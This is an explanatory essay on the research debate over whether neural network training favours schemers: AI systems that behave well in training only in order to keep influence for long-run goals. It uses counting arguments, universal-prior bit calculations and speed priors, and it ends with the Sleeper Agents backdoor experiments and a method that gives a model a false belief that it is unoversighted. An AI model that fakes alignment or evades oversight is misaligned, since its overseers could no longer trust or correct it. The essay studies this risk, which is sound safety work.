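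Without a measurement, people argue from what they know about networks in general. Belrose and Pope claim that networks favour gradual changes and behave like collections of shallow networks, which in effect means that schemers fill little weight space. The claim about shallow networks is hard to apply to current systems. As one commenter on the essay pointed out, a language model can run many times in a row and use its own earlier output, so it can carry out a long chain of reasoning even if each run is shallow. One reply in the thread is that training shaped each run to imitate the training data, so the model will scheme only where the data make scheming likely. That is reasonable for a model that only imitates text, but much less reassuring when developers also train the model on whether it succeeds at long tasks.

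Greenblatt argues that measuring by weight space might favour schemers. Suppose a system predicts the consequences of many possible actions, scores each set of predictions, and takes the action with the highest score. Its goal is the set of weights that turns predictions into a score. If the system understands its training well enough, two kinds of goal will do well. One is a goal that matches reward almost perfectly. The other is a goal of almost any long-run outcome, since the system will then behave well in order to keep its influence.

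To plan well, the system has to make many long-range predictions, but it needs a near-perfect stand-in for reward only once. Greenblatt expects that randomly drawn scoring weights would be far more likely to produce a score that mostly follows long-run outcomes than one that follows reward almost exactly. This gives a concrete reason why schemers might fill more weight space, which Hubinger's argument about Pascals does not.

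But the argument assumes that the goal has a separate place in the system, which Belrose and Pope reject, and that the system must reason about its own training to score well enough. Greenblatt admits that it isn't clear whether the prominence of a prediction inside the network determines how much weight a goal should get. His worked example also selects the goal by trying an enormous number of random scoring weights and keeping the best, whereas SGD would adjust the weights gradually in whatever direction improved the score. If the system already predicts its reward, as many systems do, SGD might find that prediction easily even if it takes up only a small share of the space.

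Wentworth believes a sound version of the argument would rely on compression. If networks generalize because compact solutions fill more weight space, then one general procedure for solving problems might fill more of it than a large collection of separate habits. Such a procedure could be pointed at many goals. But Wentworth doubts this holds for current network designs, and thinks researchers don't understand internal search or the biases of networks well enough to formalize the argument.

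Turner and Hubinger disagree about much of the case for scheming, but they agree that nobody can yet count how much parameter space each behaviour fills. Hubinger says he would be happy to count over a network's parameter space if people understood it well enough. Turner asks how Hubinger's arguments can then have been about parameters all along. Hubinger answers that he uses the most realistic substitute he can reason about, such as a measure that favours small circuits or fast programs.

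## Counting algorithms: Hubinger's calculation with bit strings

For programs, a suitable measure already exists. Computer scientists call it the universal prior, and Hubinger uses it in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* to turn the case for scheming into arithmetic. Imagine a general-purpose computer that reads its program from an endless tape of 0s and 1s, with a fair coin flip deciding each bit. Half of all tapes start with 0, a quarter start with 01, and a fraction 2<sup>−k</sup> start with any particular sequence of k bits. A program's probability is the share of tapes that make the computer run it. (Some tapes keep the computer running for ever. The usual definition discards them and scales up the rest.)

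### Why unused bits count

Suppose two kinds of program fit the same training data. One is a general rule that takes 10 bits, and the computer reads no more of the tape after that. The other uses 20 bits to memorize the data and 30 more to specify its answers to everything else. The memorizer has more than a billion versions (2<sup>30</sup>), and the rule has only one. Anyone who gave all these programs equal weight would expect overfitting, as in the addition example.

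The universal prior reverses this. The first 50 bits of the tape can take 2<sup>50</sup> forms. The rule fixes 10 of those bits and leaves 40 free, so 2<sup>40</sup> forms run it. The memorizer fixes 20 and leaves 30 free, so 2<sup>30</sup> forms run some version of it. The rule is therefore 1,024 times as likely as all the memorizers together. Hubinger argues that bits that do nothing still count. He compares them to comments in a program, which are notes for human readers that the computer skips, so adding them to the short rule does not make it a different rule.

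Belrose replies that this isn't indifference, since nobody can spread probability equally over infinitely many tapes, and the result heavily favours short programs. Hubinger answers that the indifference is between 0 and 1 at each position, and that this produces the preference for short programs. The 50-bit example supports him, because all the forms are equally likely and the rule still comes out more likely. But treating tapes equally doesn't mean treating programs equally, because the choice of computer determines which tapes run which program.

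A rule that takes 10 bits on one computer might take 300 on another. Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs with a suitable translator, so switching computers adds at most the translator's length to the shortest program for a rule. Carlsmith notes that people often ignore this extra length, and he isn't sure when that is safe. It seems safe when two programs differ by millions of bits, but a translator could easily outweigh a difference of ten. Hubinger would choose a computer whose prior generalizes about as well as real networks do. That rules out some bad choices, but two computers could have priors that generalize equally well on ordinary tests and still assign different probabilities to schemers, which give the same answers as honest systems on those tests.

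### The number of goals cancels out

Hubinger imagines a system with a world model that holds its knowledge, a search procedure that looks for plans, and an objective that ranks them. He assumes that a schemer and an aligned system need the same world model and search procedure, so only their objectives differ. The simplest aligned objective takes *a* bits. A long-term objective takes *l* bits to make it long-term and *b* more to specify what it is about. For the sake of argument, Hubinger grants that the aligned objective is shorter than any complete long-term one, so *a* < *l* + *b*, though he suspects that the aligned objective is actually longer.

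He gives no numbers, so suppose that a is 20, l is 12 and b is 15. The aligned objective then takes 20 bits and any particular scheming objective takes 27, so the aligned system is 128 times as likely as a schemer that wants paperclips. But Hubinger assumes that a system with any long-term goal will behave well in training, so the last 15 bits can be anything, which allows 32,768 different schemers. Schemers as a group are therefore 256 times as likely as the aligned system, which is also the ratio of 2<sup>−12</sup> to 2<sup>−20</sup>.

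The value of b does not affect this result. If b were 500, there would be vastly more scheming goals, but each would be correspondingly less likely, and the odds would still be 256 to 1. The argument now depends on how much training has to get right about the objective before the rest of it stops mattering, and no longer on how many things a schemer could want. If making an objective long-term took 24 bits instead of 12, the aligned system would be 16 times as likely as all the schemers combined.

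Greenblatt objects that Hubinger allows for only one objective that earns a high score without being long-term. A capable system's world model may contain many things that correlate closely with reward, and an objective based on any of them might score well enough. If there were 512 such objectives, each taking 20 bits, together they would outweigh the schemers in the original example by 2 to 1. Systems with these objectives wouldn't have exactly the goal their developers intended, but Greenblatt thinks they could still be safe in practice, for example if they cared only about the near future.

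Hubinger accepts this. He defends his version as the simplest one that is both logically sound and consistent with how networks generalize. It shows that an argument of this form can work, but to show that schemers are likely, someone would need at least rough values for a, l and the number of rival objectives, and nobody in the discussion offers any.

### A slot for the goal

The calculation treats the objective as a separate part of the system. Belrose and Pope think such a separation is unlikely, but Wentworth's compression argument gives a reason to expect it. People solve large problems by breaking them into smaller ones and using the same general method on each. A network that did this would need somewhere to store the problem it was currently solving, and that place could hold almost any goal.

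Belrose finds this argument confused. She thinks networks may be biased against search, that systems with an internal search procedure are almost always harmless, and that dangerous power-seeking doesn't require one. When she asks for a rigorous definition of search, Wentworth replies that every science had to start with informal concepts. That is a good reason to keep studying search, but it doesn't give us a value for l.

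Even if there is a separate slot for the goal, most ways of filling it may not produce a schemer. Random bits might not describe a coherent goal. Some coherent long-term goals would give a system no reason to scheme, perhaps because its developers would help it achieve them. In the example with 32,768 possible endings, schemers have no advantage if only 128 of those endings lead to scheming.

The assumption that schemers need no extra machinery is also doubtful. Carlsmith points out that scheming requires extra reasoning, including judging when to stop cooperating, which could make the program longer as well as slower. Eight more bits would cancel odds of 256 to 1. However, a system that can already make long-term plans may need little extra code for this. A system that had to learn planning from scratch would need much more.

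### Networks and tapes

Belrose's main objection is that SGD doesn't search through programs of different lengths. It adjusts the numbers in a circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time. Hubinger replies that restricting the calculation to algorithms of a fixed size is trivial, and that he usually does so. Belrose asks for an example. The 50-bit tape is a simple one, since every tape has the same length and shorter programs still account for more tapes. But that is because the computer leaves most of the tape unused, and we can't assume that a network leaves most of its weights unused too.

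One mathematical result, the Levin bound, does connect networks with program length. The probability that randomly drawn weights will give a particular function is at most about 2<sup>−K</sup>, up to a constant factor that depends on the network, where K is the length in bits of the function's shortest program. Carlsmith suspects that the result is nearly empty, because some version of it holds for every distribution of weights. Once we have described the distribution, we can describe any likely function briefly by saying where to find it.

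If the distribution itself has a short description, as it does when a few lines of code set the random weights, the bound implies that functions that need very long programs are rare. But it doesn't imply that every function with a short program is common, and it applies to networks before SGD has changed them.

Belrose also thinks that if the universal prior did describe networks, it might well predict scheming, and she sees this as a reason to reject the prior. She has in mind a speculation by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the shortest program that produces some output might simulate a simple universe where intelligent beings evolve, and that those beings might supply the right output as part of a plan to influence the world outside. Hubinger's calculation doesn't involve simulated universes, and Carlsmith gives such arguments little if any weight.

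As an alternative, Belrose suggests the neural network Gaussian process, which describes the functions that extremely wide networks compute when their weights are random. Hubinger says this is "exactly the sort of counting argument that I like", but that it is hard to draw conclusions about deception from such low-level mathematics. Belrose tells him to make the argument and says she hasn't seen it anywhere.

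She also doubts there is any definite fact about which algorithm a network runs. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, each 0 or 1. One neuron outputs 1 if either input is 1, another outputs 1 only if both are, and the network subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's. We could describe its algorithm as "either but not both" or as "take the larger input and subtract the smaller". Both descriptions are correct about every neuron for every possible input, and which one gives the shorter program depends on the programming language.

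The universal prior can avoid part of this problem by summing the probabilities of all programs that compute the same function. But whether a system is a schemer depends on its reasons for behaving well, and two equally accurate descriptions of its algorithm might imply different reasons. Counting schemers therefore requires a way to tell which systems have the relevant reasons, as well as a way to measure program length.

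Turner argues that the formal notation makes matters worse by lending authority to guesses about how networks work. Hubinger compares the notation to a proof checker, which can find a mistake in the reasoning but can't check whether the assumptions are true. The comparison is fair, because the calculation explains why the count in the overfitting parody goes wrong but gives no evidence that a real network resembles the imaginary system.

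### Fifty bits in a trillion parameters

Hubinger measures the simplicity of a network's algorithm by code length, but Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses to encode it. SGD has a limited number of parameters to work with, so an algorithm that uses fewer leaves more for other things that improve the network's score.

On this measure, a schemer's simpler goal seems to save very little. Carlsmith imagines a model with a trillion parameters that uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. That allows about a million parameters per concept, so a goal that left out the concept of honesty would save only about a millionth of the model. Even this overestimates the saving, because a schemer has to understand honesty to fake it. The saving must therefore come from directing the system towards one concept it already has instead of another.

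Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, each of which could become a goal, so a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any of them. If each bit takes one parameter, and the intended goal's label is of about average length, the simplest scheming goal can save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on why training favours simplicity. If the only benefit is that spare parameters can do other work, then 50 in a trillion is negligible, and the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning could easily outweigh the advantage of its simpler goal. But under the universal prior, a 50-bit advantage means odds of about a quadrillion to one. Carlsmith's estimate is therefore a good reason to doubt the simplicity argument only if the universal prior is a poor guide to SGD.

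If training very strongly favoured simple goals, and maximizing hydrogen happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a system trained to collect gold coins might come to want hydrogen, even though its training had nothing to do with hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. One could reply that training makes some concepts easier to turn into goals, but this would also help the intended goal and reward, since both are prominent in training. He thinks schemers probably can have simpler goals than other systems, but that the difference may be tiny.

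### Counting, simplicity and speed

Nearly two years after Belrose and Pope published their essay, a reviewer on the forum LessWrong praised its central point but could not see how a correct count of goals would work. The reviewer wrote that if training favours simplicity, it should favour simple goals instead of picking at random from a huge list. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". He noted that a list of all the goals from aardvark and abacus onwards is much longer than a list containing only helpfulness. But the string "The goal is" is also shorter than "The goal is helpfulness", and a program could stop there and use whatever random bits came next in the computer's memory as its goal. The reviewer lowered the essay's rating from 9 to 1.

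Byrnes is right if training draws programs at random from the universal prior. In the original example, a random draw would favour schemers by 256 to 1. But if training always selected the shortest complete program, it would select the aligned system, whose objective takes 20 bits, over every schemer, each of which takes 27. Carlsmith warns against confusing these two cases, since schemers as a group can be easy to specify even if no individual schemer is simple. Byrnes thinks that the simplest goal would also be badly misaligned, but that is a separate claim about which goals are simple.

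Byrnes accepts, as Hubinger did in his talk, that schemers need more computation than honest systems. The universal prior ignores running time, whereas a speed prior gives slow programs less weight. How much this lowers the weight of schemers depends on the penalty. If the penalty is one bit per doubling of running time, a schemer would have to run 256 times as long as the aligned system to lose an advantage of 256 to 1. If it is one bit per extra step, eight extra steps would be enough.

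The reviewer explained that the earlier comments had assumed networks are closer to a speed prior. Byrnes says the evidence from speed might be infinitesimal. Hubinger expects speed to matter less as networks grow, because larger networks have room for algorithms that need more computation.

By the time of the debate in 2024, Hubinger had turned to experiments. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), he and his colleagues trained language models to misbehave in response to a particular cue, then gave them safety training. He reports that the deceptive reasoning disappeared from small models but survived in large ones, and that adversarial training made it more deceptive. Turner considers this only a tiny amount of evidence about scheming, because safety training may affect deception that researchers train into a model differently from deception that a model works out for itself in pursuit of some other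 goal. Like the *Poser* models, these models don't show how often ordinary training produces schemers. A newer method might help with models that nobody has trained to deceive. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and Nellessen, 2026) trains a model on invented documents to convince it that there is no effective oversight, which gives a model that is only pretending to be aligned a reason to stop.
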